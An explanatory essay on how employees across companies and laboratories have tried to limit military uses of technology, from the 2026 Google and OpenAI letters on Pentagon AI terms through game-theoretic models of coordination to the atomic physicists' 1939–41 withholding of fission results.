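# When employees of different organisations have together limited military uses of technology

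## What counts as employee action across companies, and how can it limit a military?

A government that wants a technology for its armed forces can often find more than one organisation able to make it and negotiate with each separately. A company that refuses risks losing the work to a rival, and a company whose rivals have already agreed gains little by refusing. Since 1939, scientists, engineers and other technical workers have sometimes responded by acting together across employers to refuse military work, delay it or restrict how armed forces may use the results.

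In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI, two American developers of artificial intelligence, published an open letter about the US Department of War (the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, renamed in September 2025). The department wanted both companies to grant permissions that a third developer, Anthropic, had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

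### Cross-company action and its neighbours

Cross-company action means joint action by workers of two or more separate employers, including universities and laboratories, towards a shared demand. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, define "collective action" more broadly, without requiring a second employer. They count an event as collective if at least two current or recent employees see themselves as a group with a common cause, the cause matters to a wider public, and management did not start the event.

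Two letters from February 2026 show the effect of that requirement. In a protest inside one firm, more than 100 Google employees wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking Google to rule out surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Decoder reported on both this letter and the joint open letter, which about 175 people at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI had signed by then. The demands were nearly identical, but employees and managers at one company could learn where people at the other stood only from the joint letter. The people who started the joint letter worked for neither company, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It still counts as cross-company action because the signers were verified employees and the demand was theirs.

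A lone resignation, even a public one, does not count as employee action across companies. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google's AI laboratory over its military contracts. Such a resignation can encourage others, and it becomes part of a cross-company action when people at another employer join in a common demand.

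Agreements between companies, and positions that companies take in parallel, are separate from employee action because executives make them and can drop them. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (the uses a supplier says it will not permit), he was stating company policy. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) noted that OpenAI's proposals for enforcing those limits could face the objection Anthropic had faced, that they gave a private company too much influence over critical government work. Critics can raise that objection more forcefully against employees, who answer to neither voters nor shareholders.

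In a consumer boycott, customers apply the pressure. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, describes how the environmental group Greenpeace called on drivers in 1995 to avoid Shell because of its plan for disposing of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Sales fell, most visibly in Germany, and Shell gave up the plan. Customers have less influence over military suppliers, many of which sell little or nothing to the public. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, illustrates this by comparing Google, which depends on the public using its services, with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies more on large clients.

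### Why university and government scientists belong in the record

A history limited to company employees would leave out most of the early cases. University and government laboratories did much of the work on the atomic bomb, and academics have led or joined many of the refusals since. In 1986, for example, fourteen employees of the telephone company AT&T and thirty computer scientists from universities and other companies signed a letter to President Reagan arguing that the software for a planned missile defence would be too prone to error.

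There is also a practical reason to look beyond companies. A government refused by a company may be able to take the work to a university or to its own laboratory, and it may just as well move work from those places to a company. A study of companies alone would miss some of these moves.

Academics can also put pressure on each other. In April 2018, as Belfield recounts, 50 researchers announced they would stop all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons.

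Success by one group is only partial evidence about another's chances, because the three kinds of employment differ. A professor often chooses what to study, whereas a company engineer can usually refuse military work only by disobeying a manager or leaving. A scientist in a government laboratory who refuses weapons work is refusing the government that wants the weapon.

### Four routes to a limit

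Technical workers do not command armed forces, so they can affect a military only through something it needs. The four main possibilities are the workers' own skill, a company willing to sell to the military, legal authority and money from a legislature, and a reliable supply.

Employees can limit a military most directly by withholding scarce skills. If only sixty engineers, spread over three firms, knew how to make a certain sonar work in shallow water, and nearly all of them declined a navy's project, the navy would have to wait while it trained other people. The effect would depend on how long the training took and how many of the sixty kept refusing. In 2020, Belfield thought AI specialists were well placed to do this, because demand for them exceeded supply and a doctorate in machine learning took four years in Britain and six in the United States. But the estimates of the talent pool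 that he cites range from about 22,400 to 300,000 people. A few hundred refusals might hurt an employer if the lower estimate is right, but might have little effect if the higher one is.

Workers can also try to change management's decision without striking. For example, staff at two cloud-computing companies might tell their executives that several hundred of them will leave if either company signs a contract for selecting targets. Each board would then have to weigh the contract's revenue against what it expects to lose through departures, harder recruitment and lower output. Belfield treats employees as a veto player, someone whose agreement any change requires. He suggests that governments and managers had thought of military AI as a matter between the two of them, and found in 2018 that they also needed employees' consent.

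An employer may, however, decide to accept the losses and override that veto. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, cite the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's rule that the more an employer stands to lose from a concession, the more power workers need to win it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner gives a first-hand account of trying to make a Pentagon deal more difficult for Google internally. Google then signed the deal.

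The third possibility is to persuade legislators or the public. Radar engineers from five contractors might testify that a proposed warning system will report attacks that are not happening, and a legislature might then withhold funds until the system passes a test. Unlike a company's refusal, a law or a budget cut binds every domestic supplier at once, but it is hard to get. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and carrying it out, and they find that protest has most influence at the agenda stage. The campaign against autonomous weapons fits that pattern. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter on the subject by the time Belfield wrote, and he judged that researchers' efforts had put the issue firmly on the international agenda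 but had not produced a ban or blocked military research.

Finally, workers can make the buyer doubt a supplier's reliability. An air force may plan to depend on one company's image-analysis software for ten years. If staff at that company and its main competitor both stop work over how the air force uses the software, its planners may keep an older system in service or buy less of the new one. They may also look for a supplier with more compliant staff, or add contract terms that forbid the supplier from cutting off service. Israel's government appears to have added such terms to Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion cloud agreement with Google and Amazon. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that the agreement prevents the companies from halting services because of boycott pressure and from denying service to particular government bodies. Such clauses suggest that buyers take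 the risk seriously, but they also weaken later threats to stop work.

### A scale for outcomes

Researchers who study social movements have largely stopped measuring them by whether they succeed. Amenta and colleagues explain why. A group can miss its stated goal and still win something substantial, get what it wanted for reasons unconnected with its efforts, or provoke a backlash that leaves it worse off. Describing what happened to the military's work in each case avoids some of these problems.

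| Outcome | What happened to the work |
|---|---|
| Work stopped | The military did not obtain the capability from any supplier during the period in question |
| Work delayed or reduced | The military obtained it later than planned, or obtained less of it |
| Terms changed | The work went ahead under limits that it would otherwise have lacked |
| Work displaced | The refused work continued at another organisation |
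| No effect | The original organisation did the work as planned |

The scale classifies outcomes by how they affect the military rather than the company. If one laboratory drops a project and another takes it up the next month, the outcome is displacement, even though the first laboratory's staff got everything they asked for. If the replacement needs two years to catch up, the outcome is both displacement and delay. The outcome can also change over time, since a company that gives up a kind of work may return to it later.

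Displacement is a failure only if the aim was to constrain the military. Some people refuse because they do not want to take part themselves, and they achieve that even if someone else then does the work. The scale also does not measure whether a constraint was good. Someone who thinks elected governments should decide how to arm their forces may consider "work stopped" a harmful outcome.

### What signatures and cancelled contracts can prove

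A signature shows that a person agreed with a text and accepted some risk by signing. The risk varies, and about half of the early signers of the February 2026 letter kept their names private. Letters and petitions are by far the most common tactic, making up 73 of the 150 actions by technology workers that Boag and colleagues classified. Sources disagree on how many people signed the 2018 letter in which Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to build computer vision for drones. Belfield gives 3,000 signatures, Boag and colleagues 4,000, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan 5,000, presumably because people kept signing.

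Many employees can sign a letter without preventing the outcome they oppose. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed the joint letter by 10 March 2026. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) recounts that on 1 May the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements for the use of AI on its classified networks. This does not prove that the letter had no effect, since it might have changed the timing or terms of the agreements, but it does show that the number of signatures is not enough to judge a letter's effect.

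Cancelled contracts are better evidence, but they too mainly show what the supplier did. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Boag and colleagues list the campaign as a success, and judged by what Google did, it was one. Whether the Pentagon lost anything depends on facts such as who took over the work, how well they did it, and how long the delay was. Companies also leave contracts because of price or strategy, and they may find it convenient to let their employees take the credit or the blame.

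### The limits of the evidence

There are few cases. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan catalogued more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry and found that 25 of those between 2010 and 2020 involved AI. Only some of the 25 concerned military work, and fewer still brought together workers from different employers. One new event can therefore undermine a generalisation. In November 2025, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) pointed to some evidence that AI companies were taking on more military work with less resistance from their workers, but the joint letter appeared three months later.

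Famous cases are also over-represented. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan built their archive from news reports in English, and 58 per cent of its actions took place at seven American corporations. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles on the political influence of social movements. For the three movements with the most press coverage (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), 3 of 24 analyses, or 12.5 per cent, found weak influence or none. For all the others, 13 of 30, or 43 per cent, found weak, absent or negative influence. This suggests that anyone who studied only the famous movements would overestimate how much influence movements have. In companies, however, there may also be an opposite bias, because news reports would miss cases where engineers quietly let it be known that they would not do certain work and their employer never bid for it.

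Amenta and colleagues also list military matters among the subjects that movements find hardest to influence. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to engineers, because the review covers movements of people who lack political power and leaves out professional associations. Specialists may have a skill that the state cannot easily do without.

It is also hard to show that a movement caused an outcome. Amenta and colleagues ask whether the outcome would have appeared without the movement. Giugni thinks that even the Brent Spar affair, with its fast and visible boycott, does not quite pass this test, because someone in the political elite might have persuaded Shell to change its mind. In *Protest and Opportunity*, Kolb lists the other causes usually credited, including public opinion, the mass media, political parties and interest groups.

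A civilian case shows how easily other explanations can be overlooked. In December 2016, after Donald Trump spoke in favour of a register of Muslims, technology workers from several companies began signing a pledge not to help build databases that would single people out by religion or national origin. The pledge drew 2,843 signatures, ten large companies made similar commitments, and the new administration did not pursue the register. Boag and colleagues present this as a successful campaign. The order of events fits that reading, but it would fit equally well if officials had dropped the idea because they expected legal and political trouble. Telling the two apart would require internal papers or testimony showing that officials changed a plan, a proposal or a timetable because of what the workers did.

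For military work, such evidence is often secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the news outlet The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Employees who know more may be unable to speak, since many technology companies use non-disclosure agreements that, as Belfield points out, can bind people even after they leave. A company's refusal is usually public, but the contract of the company that replaces it may not be, so some work that seems to have stopped may have moved elsewhere.

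## Why does pressing one firm at a time work, and what could counter it?

Engineers at several companies may all want the same limit on military work and still do nothing to get it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the classic explanation. A collective good is something that everyone in a group enjoys once it exists, including those who did nothing to create it. A limit on how an army uses AI is a collective good for the people who want it. An engineer who risks a job for it bears all of that risk, shares the benefit with thousands of others, and barely changes the odds of success. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on it, unless someone coerces them or rewards them individually for taking part.

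Small groups can cooperate more successfully than large ones. Olson described an "intermediate" group, in which no member gains enough to provide the good alone but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. Such a group may or may not provide the good, and it needs some coordination to do so. The staff of a large technology company are too numerous to be such a group, but the few companies able to supply the most advanced AI are one. A government that presses those companies one at a time can therefore benefit when employees, companies, or both fail to cooperate among themselves.

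Olson's argument assumes that people act out of self-interest, and he did not think it very useful for studying religious or philanthropic groups. The wish to take no part in weapons work, whatever others do, helps to explain why some people act first, but it does not determine whether others follow.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter gives the example of a crowd of 100 people, each with a different threshold for rioting, from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins in, even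 though the other 99 people are the same.

Granovetter also applied the idea to strikes, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it. A petition that stalls at a dozen names is therefore weak evidence that few people agreed with it. Chance matters too, because if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where thresholds were spread evenly, about half would produce one rioter or none. Friendships do not reliably close a gap in thresholds either. When Granovetter's simulations gave extra weight to friends' behaviour, the crowd with the missing person rarely produced more than five to ten rioters.

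An employer can deliberately create such a gap by dismissing or reassigning the first few people to speak out. A government can treat companies in a similar way.

### Two firms and one buyer

Firms face a difficulty that Granovetter's crowd did not, because a firm that complies may win the business its rival turned down. Suppose a defence ministry separately asks two firms to accept terms that their employees oppose. Let *c* be the staff cost, the loss a firm expects in departures, recruitment and output if it accepts. The payoffs below are illustrative.

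| | Rival refuses | Rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm refuses** | 0 | −6 |
| **Firm complies** | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

A firm that complies alone gets the whole contract, worth 4. If both comply, they share the work and each gets 2. A firm that refuses alone loses 6, perhaps because the ministry blacklists it.

If its rival refuses, a firm does better by complying when 4 − *c* > 0, so when the staff cost *c* is below 4. If its rival complies, it does better by complying when 2 − *c* > −6, so when *c* is below 8. Both firms do better if both refuse than if both comply when 2 − *c* < 0, so when *c* is above 2. These three thresholds divide the staff cost into four ranges.

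| Staff cost | Best choice if rival refuses | Best choice if rival complies | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Comply | Comply | Both prefer joint compliance to joint refusal |
| 2 to 4 | Comply | Comply | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 to 8 | Refuse | Comply | Assurance game |
| Above 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Both refuse |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by giving in, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had refused. With a staff cost of 3, both firms comply and each loses 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused. Trust does not help, because a firm that is certain its rival will refuse can still gain 1 by taking the contract.

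In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold out if the others do and to give in if they do not. With a staff cost of 5, a firm that expects its rival to refuse will also refuse, because it would lose 1 by complying alone. If it expects the rival to comply, it will comply too, losing 3 instead of 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses this game under its other common name, the stag hunt.

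How sure a firm must be that its rival will refuse depends on the staff cost, *c*. If the rival will refuse with probability *q*, refusing is worth −6(1 − *q*) on average and complying is worth 2 + 2*q* − *c*, so refusing is better when *q* is greater than (8 − *c*)/4. At a staff cost of 5, a firm must be more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will refuse, while at 7 it need only be more than 25 per cent sure. So when the staff cost is 5, the ministry only has to convince each firm that there is slightly more than a one in four chance that the other will give in.

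A smaller penalty for refusing alone can also lower the staff cost at which refusing becomes a firm's best choice whatever its rival does. If a lone refuser loses *p*, the staff cost *c* must be above both 4 and 2 + *p*, so halving the penalty from 6 to 3 lowers that level from 8 to 5. Removing the penalty would still not guarantee joint refusal. With no penalty and a staff cost of 3, each firm would want to comply if the other refused and refuse if the other complied, so one of them would probably end up doing the work.

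Real firms also differ from each other. If the staff cost is 9 at one firm and 3 at the other, the first refuses and loses 6 while the second complies and gains 1. This displacement is the basic argument for organising at both firms.

The threat of resignations depends on who would leave as well as how many, so a long list of signatures may not put much pressure on a firm. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers left, but might listen if a few people who were hard to replace were ready to go. The threat also depends on what rivals do. Employees who object to their firm's contract can move to a competitor that refused it, but they have fewer places to go if every competitor has accepted. The first firm to accept may therefore weaken the bargaining position of employees at the others.

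The ministry can also change the payoffs by offering firms different terms. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, analysed a buyer who deals separately with several parties whose agreements affect one another, and asked what would change if the buyer had to offer them all the same contracts. Such a rule could matter in the two-firm example, where firms that trusted each other would both refuse at a staff cost of 5. If the ministry offers one of them an extra 2, that firm gains 1 if it complies alone and loses only 1 if both comply, so it complies whatever its rival does. The rival would then lose 3 by complying or 6 by refusing, so it complies on the original terms.

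Secrecy does not always help the buyer. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can work under some conditions when everyone can see them, but not when they are private and a party who receives an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about what the others were offered.

### More than two suppliers

When a ministry needs only one supplier, it succeeds if a single firm accepts, however many others refuse. If each firm independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 66 per cent with four firms and 43 per cent with eight. For a 90 per cent chance that all eight refuse, each firm would need an almost 99 per cent chance of refusing. These probabilities are illustrative, like the payoffs.

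The assumption that companies decide independently is unrealistic. AI companies recruit from the same pool of engineers, deal with the same government and watch one another. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 six companies had agreed to similar Pentagon contracts and only Anthropic had refused. Google, one of the six, decided after OpenAI had signed and the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic.

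Shared influences can make joint refusal more likely. Suppose that nine times in ten public opinion is strongly against a project, and each firm refuses with a probability of 0.99. One time in ten, opinion favours the project and the probability is only 0.09. Each firm still refuses 90 per cent of the time, but the chance that all eight refuse is about 83 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if their decisions were independent.

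Punishing the first firm to refuse discourages the others, because it shows them how large the penalty is and that the government will impose it. Suppose one of the eight firms has refused and each of the other seven has a 90 per cent chance of refusing too. The chance that all seven refuse is 48 per cent. If seeing the punishment lowers each firm's chance to 50 per cent, the chance that all seven refuse falls below 1 per cent. Turner similarly told Google's lawyers that if the company let the threat against Anthropic stand, the government could use the same threat in every later negotiation with Google. But if a court cancels the penalty, or the punished firm prospers anyway, the other firms may conclude that they have less to fear.

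A supplier has more bargaining power when it is clearly better than the others. Suppose the ministry values the best system at 10 and the next best at 7. If the best supplier refuses, the ministry loses 3 even when every other firm is willing, so that supplier can insist on limits that reduce its system's value to the ministry by less than 3. The ministry loses nothing if the second-best firm refuses while the best one is available. Employees at the leading company therefore have more influence than equally determined employees elsewhere, but only while the lead lasts. The lead also gives the government a stronger reason to put pressure on that company.

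### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise that binds only once a stated number of others have made it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma, whereas an unconditional one cannot. Suppose each firm in the two-firm example with a staff cost of 3 can bind itself to refuse if the other does. Each then chooses between joint refusal, worth 0, and joint compliance, worth −1, so both sign. Someone must be able to enforce the agreement, however, because a firm can gain 1 by breaking its word once the other has refused. Competition law may also restrict such agreements between rivals.

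Olson raised an objection in a footnote that applies to the pledge when it is made among thousands of employees. A critic had suggested that a large organisation could ask its members to pledge contributions and provide the good only if nearly everyone pledged. Olson replied that a member whose pledge was unlikely to decide the outcome would have no reason to make it. If the rules required every member to pledge, each could hold out for a bribe. His objection is much weaker for two firms, since each knows that its own signature is decisive.

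Whether the objection defeats an employee pledge depends on why people hold back. Some engineers would stop work alongside 2,000 colleagues but are afraid of being one of twenty. A conditional pledge addresses that fear. Others would prefer the 2,000 to stop work without them, and the pledge gives them no reason to join. Selective incentives, such as the good opinion of colleagues or a strike fund open only to those who sign, might give them one.

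*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, shows the practical difficulties. It aims to slow AI development, not limit military work, but the mechanism would be similar. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the leading laboratories promised the same. A website would publish the number of pledges at each organisation without naming the organisations. The proposal identifies no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and suggests that people would need a way to withdraw, particularly if they changed employer. Those who walked out could lose their jobs, and holders of some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

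Even when a pledge reaches its target, signers may not act on it. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was one of more than 5,000 people who signed a 2018 refusal pledge (a public promise not to do a stated kind of work) on lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believed the pledge obliged Dean to leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Dean stayed. The signers had promised not to "participate in nor support" such weapons, and it is debatable whether working for a company that sells a general-purpose model to an army counts. A pledge is harder to evade if it names the contract terms that trigger it and the action signers must then take.

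### Verified anonymous signatures

Some people agree with a public letter but are afraid to be among the first to sign. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives an example in which one person has signed and four others would sign if enough people joined them. One of the four will sign if that makes at least two names, another if it makes at least three, and the last two only if the total reaches five. The first two sign, but the letter then stalls at three names, because either of the last two signing alone would make only four. If someone collects the last two signatures privately and publishes them together, the total reaches five, which is enough for both.

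In the arrangement Cashman proposes, an administrator checks that signers are eligible, keeps their names secret, and publishes all of them at once when the total reaches a set number. If it never does, the administrator destroys the list. The rules can include quotas for particular groups. A quota for each employer would matter in a cross-company letter, since a company's managers learn little from 500 signatures if 480 come from a competitor's employees.

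The idea has some experimental support. Cashman describes a study by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 Berkeley students voted on a contentious question about sport. Attaching names to votes cut support for the socially unpopular position by roughly half. When students could have their names attached only if enough others voted the same way, support stayed close to its level under secret voting. However, these students risked their peers' disapproval rather than their salaries.

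A secret list can leak, and an employer could set up a false one as a trap. Opponents might sign so that they can disown the letter when it is published, leaving the genuine signers with fewer co-signers than promised. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, adds that the method works best when a few people are already committed and the target is within reach. If the committed group is large enough to meet the target alone, secrecy only adds effort. The gain can also be small. In one worked example, which rates how favourable conditions are from 0 to 1, people begin to sign an open letter at 0.643 and a conditional one at 0.618.

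Many employees already choose some anonymity. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories to a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, which had 867 named and 267 anonymous entries on 28 July 2026. Verified anonymous signatures can show managers how many employees object, but they don't show who would resign, and colleagues cannot use them to find one another and organise. Once a letter is published, its signers have done what they agreed to do, whereas employees who promise to strike must still carry out that promise, and neither secrecy nor a threshold guarantees that they will.

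### Knowing where the others stand

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed a joint open letter in February 2026 were trying to create common knowledge. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their aim of "shared understanding and solidarity", and their view that dividing the companies works only if none of them knows where the others stand.

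In the assurance game they would largely be right. Suppose both firms know that the staff cost is 5 at each, and the ministry approaches them in turn without offering either a better deal. The first firm can refuse, knowing that the second will then prefer to refuse too. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) reaches a similar result for an attacker with two possible victims. If both victims know that the attacker will come for the second after conquering the first, the second joins the fight. The attacker can conquer both without resistance only if the second victim is unsure whether its turn will come.

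Unlike the second victim, a technology company may gain business when the government punishes its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma range, with a staff cost of 3, the second firm will take the contract if the first refuses. The first firm can foresee this, so it complies, and better information only confirms what it expects the second firm to do.

People may fail to hold out together even when they all know that each of them would do so if enough others did. Cashman shows that people who all know the same facts can settle on either silence or speaking out, depending on what they expect the others to do. Being open about support is also risky for organisers, because a letter that few people sign at one company shows the government where to press.

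### Shared legal defence and binding law

Companies can reduce the penalty for refusing by helping one another to challenge it in court. They might pay for a joint case or file amicus briefs, in which outsiders to a lawsuit give the court their views. In the two-firm example, a defence that cut the expected penalty from 6 to 3 would make refusal the best choice at any staff cost above 5. It would not change the choice of a firm whose staff cost was 3, because that firm would still be tempted to take the whole contract. A court may also take months to rule, and even if it cancels the punishment, the government does not have to buy from the firm.

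Paying for the defence is a collective action problem, because a ruling against the government protects every supplier, including those that stayed out of the case. Olson found that in small groups the member with the most to gain tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. According to Turner, Microsoft filed a brief after Anthropic sued but Google did not, although he had urged its lawyers to file one. Several Google employees, including Dean, signed a brief as individuals. Turner thinks that, besides supporting Anthropic's case, their brief made Pentagon officials more hesitant about relying on Google, and he cites press reports to that effect.

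A law that forbids a particular military use removes the incentive that defeats the other remedies, because no domestic firm can win a contract by permitting what its rival refused. Nobody has to trust a competitor or risk being the first to refuse. Such a law would even limit contracts that allow "any lawful use", since the forbidden use would no longer be lawful. It also answers the objection that unelected people are setting the limits.

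The government applying the pressure usually has a large part in making the law, so it may oppose a restriction, write exceptions into it or persuade a later legislature to repeal it. A domestic law does not bind foreign suppliers or other countries' armed forces, and if it regulates only companies, the government can do the work in its own laboratories. The law is also hard to enforce when the use is secret. Employees must first persuade the legislature to act, and meanwhile the government can keep negotiating with each company separately.

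## How far did the atomic scientists limit the making, use and control of the bomb?

Between 1939 and 1946, many of the same physicists tried a voluntary agreement between laboratories, then a petition to their government, and finally a campaign for a law. They first tried to keep an atomic weapon from Germany, and after Germany's defeat they tried to restrain the government that employed them.

### Keeping fission out of the journals

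In the winter of 1938–39, physicists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split (or fission) released enough new neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based largely on the participants' papers, reports that in 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

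Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission, and he took his proposal to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought that a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought caution meant assuming that it would happen.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that a cable might follow if the Americans decided on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

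By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Germany had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and he asked the *Physical Review*, an American journal, to hold the Columbia papers. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected Joliot to give in if the Americans held firm, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs.

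At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr accepted the plan despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

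Joliot refused in early April. He had little sympathy with secrecy, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. If others broke it, the French could lose the credit for their discoveries and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An erroneous news release had also led them to think the Washington group had announced the crucial result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, blamed the refusal on a letter that American physicists had sent to the *Physical Review* before all of them had joined the agreement. In both accounts, the French thought the Americans were already publishing. Weart suggests that they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American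 had written to them.

The French then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries. One refusal defeated the plan because any government could read a published result. Even unanimous agreement might have gained only months. By February 1940, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out, without publishing it, that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

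### How American journals became secret

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back one of his papers and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, to hold back his thesis. He also suggested to a government committee that young physicists who gave up publication should receive extra pay, which Olson would later call a selective incentive. The committee left the matter to the physicists, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that they censor themselves.

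In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system for withholding sensitive fission papers that did not require every laboratory to agree first. As chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Physicists read the papers, released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a few colleagues. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, without government involvement.

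Breit needed only a few editors, and he approached them with the standing of the National Academy. The war also helped, because the French army was collapsing as he wrote. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed withholding papers six months earlier. However, Soviet physicists noticed in 1940 that well-known names had vanished from the journals, and inferred that the Americans had a programme.

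### Did the graphite secret hold Germany back?

The best-known withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. The reactors then planned needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but complied when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request.

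In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. They depended on Norway for it, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart thought that publishing the American figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also treats Bothe's result as an error with profound consequences for the German programme.

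Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data and found that the German graphite really was worse. The table gives neutron absorption in millibarns (lower is better) and impurities as the equivalent amount of boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons.

| Material | Absorption, wartime figure | Absorption, corrected | Boron equivalent, corrected (parts per million) |
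|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, ordinary American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from purer American coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | – |

Bothe and the Americans both overestimated absorption by about a fifth because they relied on the same faulty measurement of another property of carbon. The Germans also learned about the impurities without American help, when Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. The German army acknowledged the boron in a February 1942 review but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

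The Americans succeeded in making pure enough graphite because they found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite the highest wartime production priority. Siemens had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, before Fermi had a figure to withhold. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied some purer graphite in 1940, but only a small quantity, whereas the Americans planned to use about 250 tons in their reactor. If Park and colleagues are right, withholding Fermi's figure did little to hinder Germany, because the Germans might have searched for impurities earlier if they had known it, but they would still have lacked the coke.

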